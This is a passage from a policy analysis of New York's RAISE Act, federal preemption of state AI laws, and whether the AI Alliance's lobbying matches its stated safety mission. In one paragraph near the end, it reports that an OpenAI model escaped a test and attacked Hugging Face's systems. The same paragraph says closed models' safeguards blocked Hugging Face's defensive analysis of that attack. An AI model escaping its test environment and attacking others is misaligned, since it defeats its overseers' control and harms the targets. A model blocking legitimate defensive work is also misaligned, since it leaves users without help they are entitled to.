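The amended RAISE Act no longer mentions knowledge distillation. Under the official text, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold, although National Law Review has described the act as still covering distilled models. Anonymous sources told Transformer journalist Issie Lapowsky that the distillation rule was meant to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). The AI Alliance had complained on its campaign page that the June bill left out smaller foreign developers. Removing the distillation rule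 gave the Alliance something it wanted but also made this complaint more justified.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the highest penalty for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million. The June bill also let the attorney general seek an injunction. The enacted article mentions only civil penalties, although other state laws may still allow injunctions.

Some parts of the act became stricter. The number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic fell from at least 100 to more than 50. The attorney general no longer has to prove that a developer knew a statement was false, though developers can argue that they made it reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must also register with the new office, share the cost of running it, and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The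 office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

The exemption for academic research now covers only universities in New York State. Cornell and New York University still qualify, but Dartmouth, Yale and Carnegie Mellon, which belong to the AI Alliance, apparently do not. This makes little practical difference unless one of them trains a frontier model.

### Where the new wording came from

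On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act. City & State (2025), a New York political magazine, obtained the draft and reported that the replacement text came almost word for word from SB 53. Bloomberg Government, whose journalists also saw the draft, reported in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that it would remove key provisions the industry opposed. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act if legislators refused a full replacement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

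Her draft was weaker than the law New York eventually enacted. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents and capped every penalty at $1 million, as David Dayen reported in The American Prospect. Over the next ten days, legislators won back several provisions, described in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025):

- Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, including when they only have good reason to believe that one has occurred.
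- Frameworks must describe "in detail" how developers handle risks, where Hochul's draft asked only how they approached them.
- A new state office oversees the law, with broader authority than California's officials have.

These negotiations explain most of the Alliance's successes and failures. SB 53 has no release ban and no rule on distillation, so copying it removed both from the RAISE Act. SB 53 also has a threshold of 10^26 operations and covers internal use, so those provisions stayed despite the Alliance's objections. The 72-hour deadline came back because legislators insisted on it. Every change in the table can be explained without the Alliance's involvement.

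Lobbying may still have affected New York's law through California's. San Francisco Public Press reported that Senator Wiener softened SB 53 after industry lobbyists complained that early drafts were too restrictive. Dayen wrote that OpenAI and other large technology companies had influenced the changes. When Hochul copied SB 53, she also copied those changes. The AI Alliance probably had little part in this indirect influence. It commented on the expert report that preceded SB 53, but the Assembly committee's register does not list it among the bill's opponents.

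### Why Hochul chose California's text

Hochul said she wanted clearer rules that matched California's. She wrote in her approval message that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Mark Berman and Gabriel Oberfield report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also quotes her as saying that the law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. This explains why she used California's wording, but not why she initially wanted to give up the stricter deadline, which does not conflict with California's.

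Part of the industry also wanted New York to match California. According to Dayen, Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, had told The New York Times that the RAISE Act should look more like SB 53. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original wording to SB 53, and that Hochul's draft went further than the association had asked. These accounts could both be true if Tech:NYC wanted the laws to be closer but not identical, in which case Hochul was not simply carrying out its requests.

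Companies and investors also lobbied Hochul directly. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by mid-November technology groups were pressing her to reject the act. Ron Conway, who opposed the act, and Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for her. But Bores held one too, and it raised $250,000 for her campaign. Sources suggested to Dayen that Hochul had delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions.

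The super PAC Leading the Future may have frightened Hochul. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had read the draft, said "my gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". The group's first attack advertisement against Bores appeared in the same week as the draft, probably too late to have prompted a full rewrite of the act. But the group had already promised to spend $100 million on elections, and Hochul was up for re-election in 2026. The group also donated to her campaign, according to San Francisco Public Press.

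The fourth explanation is federal pressure. President Trump announced that week that he would sign an executive order against state AI laws, and he signed it on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her draft. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) placed her proposal in the context of this plan. Hochul may have expected a law shared with California to be easier to defend. But she publicly presented the act as a response to federal inaction, and neither Lapowsky nor Dayen quotes an official saying the order influenced her.

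The AI Alliance's advertisements began 16 days before Hochul sent her draft, so they could have affected her decision. But companies, investors and other associations were lobbying her during the same weeks, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the advertisements influenced her. The Verge called the Alliance "part of the charge to defang" the act, which fairly describes its aim but is not evidence of its effect. Lapowsky's and Dayen's accounts of the rewrite both discuss Tech:NYC, Leading the Future and the American Innovators Network, but neither mentions the Alliance.

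These explanations can all be partly true. A governor who already wanted to match California may have found it easier to do so because donors, companies and a hostile president made a stricter law politically risky.

### What would separate the explanations

The influence of lobbying is the difference between the law a state enacted and what it would have enacted without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers have to estimate the difference. They can check how much of what a group wanted became law, as Junk did for European coalitions. They can also ask the people involved who was influential, or trace how a bill's text changed after particular meetings and letters.

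Checking which opponents got what they wanted is a poor way to judge who influenced the RAISE Act, because so many of them wanted the same things. CCIA (2025) objected to making developers liable for other people's actions and warned of the effect on open-source AI. Venture investors made a similar argument about open-source developers in a letter that Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*. On 17 June 2025, five days after the legislature's vote, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the act, partly because he thought it placed liability on the wrong people (*Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). By this method, the removal of the release ban would count as a success for all of these opponents as well as for the AI Alliance.

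R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the trade associations' joint letter, objected to regulating models before their release. CCIA dates the letter to 12 May 2025, four weeks before the Alliance wrote to the legislative leaders.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts to study regulatory capture in American AI policy. Capture means that an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Experts named agenda-setting as one of the industry's channels of influence in 15 interviews and academic capture in 10. The study records what experts believed and does not measure effects on any particular bill, but it suggests that comparing two versions of a law can miss some of the industry's influence. If companies persuade legislators early on that licensing AI models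 is unrealistic, licensing never appears in a bill, so no later draft will show its removal.

For the RAISE Act, four kinds of evidence would help:

- **Drafts.** Earlier drafts from Hochul's office would show when she settled on SB 53. If one from before 23 November already used its text, the Alliance's advertisements could not have caused the choice. Journalists have described only the draft of 9 December. An email in which a lobbyist suggested using SB 53 would be stronger evidence still.
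- **Meeting records.** The governor's calendar and the state's lobbying reports could show which groups met her staff and when. The press accounts of the negotiations do not mention a meeting with the AI Alliance. A meeting would prove access, though not influence.
- **Timing.** The known dates fit several explanations equally well, because the advertisements, the fundraisers, the super PAC's attack and Trump's announcement all fell within a few weeks.
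- **Testimony.** Bores blamed pressure from "Big Tech" for the rewrite, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, while Senator Gounardes pointed to venture capitalists. Both men took part in the negotiations, but they also had a political interest in blaming an unpopular opponent. Hochul's office had the opposite interest.

Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, welcomed the coordination between states in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*. American Innovators Network, in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised the needs of small technology companies but complained that the act still added to a patchwork of state laws. These statements confirm that both opponents preferred the amended act to the original, but they don't show that lobbying by either group led to the amendments.

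### Attempts to override state laws

The industry suffered its largest defeat in Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. The moratorium would have protected AI developers from laws like the RAISE Act in every state, so it would have helped them far more than any single amendment in New York. Later that year, its supporters also failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill.

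After these failures, the White House tried to restrain the states without a new law. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of their federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024.

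The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. A court may decide whether EPIC is right, but federal pressure can affect state lawmakers before then.

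Colorado may be an example. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's 2024 act. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to replace the act, but business groups had also warned about its costs, so, as in New York, it is hard to tell what caused the change.

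The evidence of federal influence is more direct in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

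The evidence of federal influence in Utah is a dated letter to a named legislator who could block the bill, followed by the result the letter asked for. The Senate might have dropped the bill anyway, since most bills fail for ordinary reasons. Still, the case for federal influence is much stronger than the case that the AI Alliance changed New York's RAISE Act, for which there is no comparable evidence. Fiefia suffered no obvious political damage, and in June 2026 he unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

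### Laws that passed over the industry's objections

CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026 and asked for a veto two months later, but Governor Lamont signed the bill. Broadband Breakfast counts this among the industry's defeats. CCIA might still have won changes to the text between the hearing and the final vote. Finding out would require comparing successive versions of the bill, as was done for the RAISE Act.

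Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It has requirements similar to SB 53's and adds independent audits of whether developers comply with safety rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's legislature had left out such audits, which trade associations opposed. That concession gave developers little protection once Illinois required audits, because a large AI company usually has customers in every state.

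The audit requirement also weakens Gounardes's claim, made when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, that New York had passed the strongest AI safety law in the country. Bores told City & State, more modestly, that the act had proved such laws could go further than SB 53. Illinois has since gone further than SB 53 too.

Industry lobbying seems to have been better at weakening bills than at stopping them. New York, California and Connecticut all enacted laws that trade associations had opposed. But this comparison is biased because it mainly includes well-known bills that reached a governor. Utah's bill died earlier and attracted less attention, and legislators may have decided not to introduce other bills because they expected opposition.

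### The FRONTIER Act and the position in December 2026

The latest attempt to replace state rules with a federal law began in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would almost certainly use it to challenge state measures in court.

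The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in New York and California. It would originally have barred state duties such as incident reporting, which are central to the RAISE Act, SB 53 and Illinois's law. The bill would leave other state rules in place, including those that protect children.

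The revised version that Trahan summarised on 19 November has "floor preemption", which would leave in force any state law that is more protective than the federal law. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if the federal deadline were 15 days, and Illinois could keep its audit requirement. Judging which law is more protective would be harder if a state law were stricter than the federal law on one duty and more lenient on another.

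The change is still a proposal. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to it. She may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her position became stronger after the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Those majorities take office in January 2027. President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

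The industry still wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies needed consistent rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Both favour consistency, so they disagree mainly about how strict a national law should be. Fiefia, who was also on the panel, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, as Kate Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

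New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It has opened a registration portal for large developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton, a public university, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the developers' safety frameworks.

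Hochul may also tighten the law she weakened. In September 2026, she said she would look for ways to build on it, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. She raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, as Nicholas Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The AI Alliance had objected to a similar shutdown requirement in SB 1047.

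## Stated missions compared with policy positions

The AI Alliance says that it wants AI to be open, safe and useful to everyone. Most of its positions on laws and regulations could be predicted from its commitment to openness alone, but its commitment to safety is less predictive. The Alliance has run safety projects and recommended voluntary safeguards, but it is not known to have supported any binding safety rule for developers of frontier models. A member university that objects to this record could ask for a disclaimer, register its dissent or leave, but none is publicly known to have done any of these over SB 1047 or the RAISE Act.

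### A test for mission statements

A simple way to test a group's stated mission is to list the group's positions on actual bills and regulations and ask whether someone who knew only the mission would have predicted them. If someone who knew only who paid the group's dues would have predicted them just as well, the mission explains little.

Groups choose which bills to comment on, and most write to lawmakers when they feel threatened. A list of a group's positions therefore tends to make the group look more hostile to regulation than its members are.

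In June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) gave its mission as making AI "open, trusted, safe and useful for all of society". On its About page, it also says it promotes transparency, safety and responsible development. "Useful for all of society" rules out almost nothing, since no organisation claims the opposite. "Open" and "safe" are more specific, and a bill can advance one at the expense of the other.

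The Association, the AI Alliance's lobbying arm, has a different stated mission, which is to ensure a "vibrant, competitive AI industry built on open innovation" that brings economic growth and opportunity. The page that states this mission mentions safety only in a list of services for projects. The two arms share five targets for 2026, none of which measures safety: more than $100 million in funding, 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year), 500 contributing organisations, 10,000 contributors and a network of 250,000 people.

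The two missions are compatible, since a charity can study safety while its partner promotes an industry. But a university that joined because of the word "safe" is a member of the charity, whose partner, the Association, signed the letter against the RAISE Act.

### The Alliance's policy record

The table lists the Alliance's main known positions on American AI policy. The last two columns show whether each position follows from a commitment to openness and from a commitment to safety.

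| Subject | AI Alliance's position | Follows from openness? | Follows from safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inquiry into open-weight models, 2024 | Wanted rules based on research into the models' added risk | Yes | Partly |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed; asked for three amendments | Yes | Only if openness makes AI safer |
| Federal draft guidance on misuse, 2024 | Supported testing before release; objected to monitoring of open models | Yes | Mostly |
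| Federal AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Wanted public computing for research, government use of open models and no export controls on them | Yes | Mostly unrelated |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Opposed; asked for no specific amendments | Partly | Only if openness makes AI safer |
| SB 53, 2025 | Absent from the Assembly committee's register | Unclear | No; support would be expected |

The Alliance has also done technical work on safety. In its comment on the Action Plan, the AI Alliance (2025) listed a taxonomy of AI evaluations, risk assessments for particular fields, and Safety BAT, a public leaderboard of safety tests. These projects are useful contributions, but they don't conflict with any member's business, so they are weak evidence of how the Alliance would respond to safety measures that did.

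The AI Alliance has come closest to supporting a binding rule in its statement on SB 1047, where it recommended that California regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the development of models. This would have moved duties from companies that build models, such as IBM and Meta, to businesses that use them. Some of those businesses are also members, so the proposal would still have burdened some members of the coalition. But the Alliance did not name a use that the state should restrict or a duty that those businesses should have. A year later, in a post about its RAISE Act letter, it again favoured "risk-based approaches to governance" in general terms.

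The Alliance endorsed a federal bill, the CREATE AI Act, in its Action Plan comment. The bill would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. Universities would benefit directly, so the Alliance's academic members probably welcomed the endorsement. However, the bill supports a research programme and would not require developers to do anything.

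The AI Alliance once listed as work in progress a reply to an Australian government survey on AI "guardrails" and a document setting out its policy group's principles. If either endorsed mandatory duties for developers, this assessment would change, because the Alliance would have supported a binding rule.

### The 2023 executive order

The Alliance's own documents show that it helped carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and tried to keep the resulting rules from restricting open-weight models. The Verge listed the order among the safety policies the Alliance had lobbied against, but the documents do not support that description.

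Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It led the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, to ask the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The AI Alliance's *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* described the consultation as a way to help ensure that such models are developed and used "safely and ethically".

The agency concluded in July 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights for now but should monitor the risks and be ready to act. The AI Alliance welcomed this conclusion and praised the order's principle of "a fair, open, and competitive ecosystem".

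The Alliance was more critical of draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, on the misuse of AI models. NIST had suggested that developers should be able to withdraw access to a model and monitor its use after release. In its comment, the Alliance said this was inconsistent with open models, whose developers give up central control. But it also asked NIST to build on the executive order, which suggests that it did not oppose the order.

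The Verge may have meant the Alliance's criticism of this draft guidance, or private lobbying that left no public document. Based on the published evidence, it would be more accurate to say that the Alliance "lobbied on the implementation of the order."

### Is "safety" a label or a belief?

The Alliance's record has two plausible explanations. Its members may have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation and use the word "safety" to make that interest sound respectable. Or the Alliance may believe that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine a model and fix its faults. If so, opposing a bill that discourages open release is part of its safety mission.

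Both explanations predict opposition to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, so the opposition alone is not evidence for one over the other. The table shows where they differ.

| Test | If safety is a label | If the Alliance believes openness brings safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill exempts open-weight models | It still opposes the bill if members would pay | It drops its opposition | None of the three state bills did this |
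| A bill requires disclosure but does not ban any release | It opposes the bill or stays silent | It supports the bill | Silent on SB 53, as far as is known |
| Lawmakers could limit strict rules to closed models | It does not suggest this | It suggests this | It asked for open-source exceptions in 2024 but not in 2025 |
| Safety advice would cost its members effort | It gives little | It gives detailed advice | It gave detailed advice to NIST |
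| It has to persuade the public | It uses whatever argument works | It mainly argues from openness and safety | Its advertisements were about jobs |

An open-weight exemption would best test whether the Alliance is using openness as a pretext, because it would remove the group's main stated objection but leave the costs for companies with closed models. The Alliance did ask California for such exceptions, which it would have had less reason to do if openness were a pretext, but it never promised to support the bill in return. The European Union's AI Act offers a partial test because it spares openly licensed general-purpose models some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. The policy group's list of publications, which predates the RAISE Act campaign, includes nothing on the EU law.

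The AI Alliance's comment to NIST is the best evidence that it takes safety seriously. The Alliance wrote that developers of open models should test them for potential misuse and fine-tune them before release. It also wrote that after release, developers should collect reports of harmful outputs and could offer rewards to people who find security flaws. These measures take staff time and money, so recommending them suggests that the Alliance cares about more than its members' costs.

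That comment also makes the AI Alliance's later opposition to the RAISE Act harder to explain. In it, the Alliance told NIST that developers of open models cannot anticipate every misuse but "can and should identify the most significant ones" and take practical measures against them. The RAISE Act was concerned with mass casualties and comparable damage, and misuses that cause such harm are surely among the most significant. Yet the Alliance told New York's legislative leaders in a letter that it was infeasible for open-source developers to anticipate and mitigate malicious uses. The two documents can still be reconciled. The comment concerned voluntary guidance while the act carried penalties, and a developer may accept a task as good practice but object to being fined for doing it badly.

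The Alliance also asked NIST to judge models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible:

*Marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it*

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone causes a disaster using textbooks and existing software, and a 1.2 per cent chance once a new model is available. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, which may be small enough to accept. But if regulators count each earlier open model as existing technology, ten successive releases could each add 0.2 points and pass the test, and together triple the original risk to 3 per cent. The marginal-risk standard is reasonable for judging a single model, as long as regulators keep the starting point fixed.

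Of everything in the record, the campaign against the RAISE Act best fits the commercial explanation. On its campaign page, the AI Alliance dismissed the act's safety rationale as a "red-herring" and complained that the act would penalise "well-resourced U.S. AI developers". That complaint applies equally to companies that never publish a model's weights. Although it dismissed safety as a reason for the act, the Alliance also criticised the exemption for academic research because university models might have safety problems of their own.

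If openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine the models, closed models need outside scrutiny more. A group that believed this could have asked New York to keep the disclosure duties for closed models and relax them for open ones. The Alliance instead asked the legislature to stop the whole bill. There was little time for amendments before the vote, but the Alliance had months to propose them while Governor Hochul considered the bill.

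#### Evidence from other supporters of openness

Many organisations that do not sell AI also believe that openness has safety benefits. The NTIA received 362 comments on open-weight models, and the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises more than thirty of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the civil liberties group EPIC, and researchers from Stanford and Princeton all saw benefits in open models. MLCommons, the benchmark developer whose director sits on the board of the Alliance's charity, argued that open weights help people develop safety tests. Its safety working group includes companies with closed models and companies with open ones, so its view is hard to dismiss as serving one side of the industry.

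A belief in openness is respectable, but it does not by itself lead to opposing safety laws. EPIC thinks open weights may allow more independent evaluation, and it also defends state AI laws against federal preemption. Some of the academics who supported SB 1047 worked with open-weight models every day. Something else must explain why the Alliance opposed such laws, and its members' costs are an obvious possible reason.

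Associations with no particular commitment to openness also use this argument. CCIA, whose members include companies with closed models, used it against the RAISE Act. The Alliance's use of the argument therefore does not show whether the Alliance is committed to openness.

Companies' positions on openness also tend to match their products. In July 2026, EMARKETER's *Tech alliance over open-source models could lower costs and reduce vendor lock-in* noted that Anthropic, which had not signed that month's letter on open weights, was the only major American AI laboratory without an open model. Its products may have determined its position, or it may have withheld its weights because it already thought publishing them was dangerous.

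An incident that month gave the belief some practical support. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and belongs to the Alliance, tried to use closed models to analyse an attack on its systems, but their safeguards blocked the work. It turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test. An open model was thus useful for defence, and keeping a model closed had not prevented the attack. But the incident did not test the main concern behind the state bills, that someone might use a model to cause mass casualties.

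A week later, AI Alliance members IBM, Red Hat, Databricks and Snowflake joined Hugging Face and Nvidia in founding the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that builds open security tools. In their letter on open weights, Microsoft and the other signatories were also franker about the "real and distinct risks" than the AI Alliance was in its campaign against the RAISE Act.

#### The "other side"

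By July 2026, the AI Alliance was recruiting paying members for the Association by warning that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". The Alliance does not identify the other side. If it meant the groups that campaign for AI safety laws, the description has some basis, since Public First had just outspent Leading the Future in the Bores race. But Leading the Future, which like the Alliance wants light regulation, was also well funded.

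Both explanations are compatible with the warning, because people with sincere beliefs also have opponents. But its language is strange for a coalition that includes universities, because some of the academics on the other side, who signed the letter supporting SB 1047, work for the Alliance's own members.

The Alliance's commitment to openness looks genuine. It asked the Biden and Trump administrations for much the same treatment of open models, although it talked more about safety to Biden's and more about economic growth and competition to Trump's. Safety seems to be a real but secondary aim, which the Alliance pursues through voluntary measures and leaves out of its case when another argument would be more persuasive. From 2025, its state lobbying became harder to distinguish from an ordinary trade association's.

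### Two comparisons

Chamber of Progress, an ordinary trade association, opposed all three of the same bills, although its stated mission might have suggested that it would support at least one. Its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* describes it as a centre-left coalition that works to ensure that all Americans benefit from technology and that the industry "operates responsibly and fairly". Todd O'Boyle, its senior technology policy director, compared SB 1047 to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*.

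Chamber of Progress's policy positions would have been easier to predict from its funding by technology companies than from its stated mission. In the joint letter against the RAISE Act, Chamber of Progress (2025) and its co-signatories did ask lawmakers to target specific misuses of AI, support safety research and enforce existing laws. Like the AI Alliance, they did not propose a new duty for developers of frontier models.

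The groups differed over SB 53, which had no ban on releasing a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Chamber of Progress as an outright opponent, while the AI Alliance does not appear in its register. This is modest evidence that the Alliance cares about open release in particular and doesn't oppose every safety bill. The evidence is only modest because the Alliance was setting up its two new organisations that summer and may have been too busy to take a position.

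The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower role. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to develop safety practices for frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It says it does not lobby, which is easy to check because it should then take no position on any bill. Staying out of lobbying helps members who disagree about legislation share research on dangerous capabilities without first agreeing on what the law should be.

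A group that does not lobby can still affect policy when others use its work. In its comment to NIST, the AI Alliance cited the Forum's advice on evaluations to support judging models by their marginal risk. Meta belonged to both groups, so it could help write technical advice in the Forum and benefit when the Alliance used it in a lobbying document. There is nothing improper in this.

### Members that favour regulation

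A company can support a bill while funding an association that lobbies against it. Showing such a conflict requires evidence that the company belonged to the association at the time, that it supported a particular bill, and that the association opposed the same bill. Few public examples meet all three conditions.

Anthropic (2025) gave the clearest public support for a bill when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, which put it at odds with the industry associations Chamber of Progress, TechNet and CCIA. Anthropic agreed with them that frontier AI would be best regulated at the federal level, but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for federal action. The register does not list the associations' members, so it does not show whether any of Anthropic's dues helped pay for their opposition.

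ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and the head of Anthropic all called for more government oversight of AI in September 2026. Such general calls are weak evidence of the companies' positions on particular laws. xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act earlier that year, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund Leading the Future. Brockman gave the money himself, so it does not prove that OpenAI as a company held two positions.

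Companies and the groups connected to them may also agree on policy. *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, records that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047 under its own name and that an industry group "with ties to Google" opposed the RAISE Act. Both opposed AI safety bills, but the ties do not establish whether Google asked the group to do so.

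No member of the AI Alliance is known to have publicly supported SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. The University of California backed SB 53, but the Alliance had not registered opposition to it. The Partnership on AI, a founding member, told the NTIA that all foundation models, open or closed, need measures to reduce their risks. It called voluntary frameworks "part of the solution", which leaves room for law. This differs in emphasis from the Alliance's position but is not a dispute over a bill.

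A company may stay in an association despite disagreeing with some of its positions, because the association works on many issues. If the company agrees with ninety of the association's hundred positions, leaving over one of the other ten would mean losing the association's help on the ninety. Staying also lets the company support a regulation in public and still benefit if the association defeats it. Outsiders can test the company's sincerity by checking whether it objects when the association's lobbying conflicts with its public position.

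Companies have made such objections over climate policy. In 2009, Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board over the same issue but remained a member. Both made clear that the Chamber did not speak for them on climate, and Nike kept the other benefits of membership.

### Neutral universities in a lobbying coalition

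Many American universities have decided not to take official positions on political questions. The usual model is the University of Chicago's Kalven Report of 1967, which argued that a university should be a home for critics without acting as one. An official position could discourage professors and students who disagree with it. The report made an exception for measures that threaten the university's own mission.

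Several universities with ties to the AI Alliance adopted similar policies in 2024. Dartmouth calls its policy "institutional restraint". Penn decided to stop commenting on public events that do not directly affect its work, and Yale's president accepted a committee's advice that university leaders should generally avoid statements on political matters.

These policies mainly concern what a university's leaders say, so joining an association does not obviously breach them. Universities also belong to higher education associations that lobby on research funding and student aid. Such lobbying usually falls under the policies' exception for a university's own mission.

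An AI safety bill is harder to classify. If it threatens academic research, the exception to neutrality applies, and the university can examine the bill and state its own position. If it does not, a neutral university has no reason to let either side use its name. In either case, neutrality does not support leaving the decision to an association run by companies.

Universities can reasonably reply that a computer science department may join a coalition to share datasets, and that few readers of an association's letter will think the university wrote it. If universities had to check every statement by every organisation they belonged to, they would spend more time on politics. This reply is convincing for a group that lobbies occasionally on technical matters, but weaker for one whose lobbying arm advertises the size of the whole membership while raising money for campaigns.

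### What a university could do

The easiest remedy is a disclaimer, which the Alliance already uses in some documents. Its comment to NIST and its March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan both say their content is "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". The Alliance included no such sentence in its statement against SB 1047 or its letter against the RAISE Act, when state lawmakers were about to vote. A university could ask the Alliance to use the sentence everywhere, including in advertisements, without revealing the university's own view of any bill.

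The Alliance already gives its steering committee five working days to object to a new member, and it could give all members the same time to read a draft position. For the RAISE Act letter of 10 June 2025, it would have had to circulate a draft by 3 June. That was feasible, because other associations had sent their letter against the bill on 12 May. The Alliance had even more time before the advertisements. Advance notice would help little in an emergency, such as an overnight amendment. It would not stop the Alliance from going ahead, but a university could no longer say that it had not known about the position.

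A member could ask to be left out of an Alliance position. But if ten of 200 members did so, a lawmaker might assume that the other 190 agreed, although many of them might never have read the draft. An opt-in list avoids this because each member on it chose to be there. An association would resist such a list, probably because it would be much shorter.

A coalition letter could name the members who disagreed with it, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. This would give lawmakers the most information. It suits a university that has studied a bill and wants to state its view, but it would conflict with a policy of neutrality because dissenting also means taking a position. A neutral university would do better with a disclaimer or an opt-in list.

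A university that leaves an association no longer lends its name to the association's campaigns. It also loses its place in the working groups, and its researchers may have to find other ways to collaborate with the member companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, left a similar organisation, the Partnership on AI, in 2020, saying that it had seen too little evidence of the Partnership changing its corporate members' behaviour. As an advocacy group, Access Now could explain its departure in public. A neutral university might prefer to let its membership lapse quietly, but then lawmakers would learn nothing from its decision.

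ETH Zurich's absence from the Alliance's later lists of directors does not show that it left the coalition. Other universities may have complained privately. A university could settle the matter by publishing a short statement that its membership covers only research and that the Alliance has no authority to speak for it on legislation.
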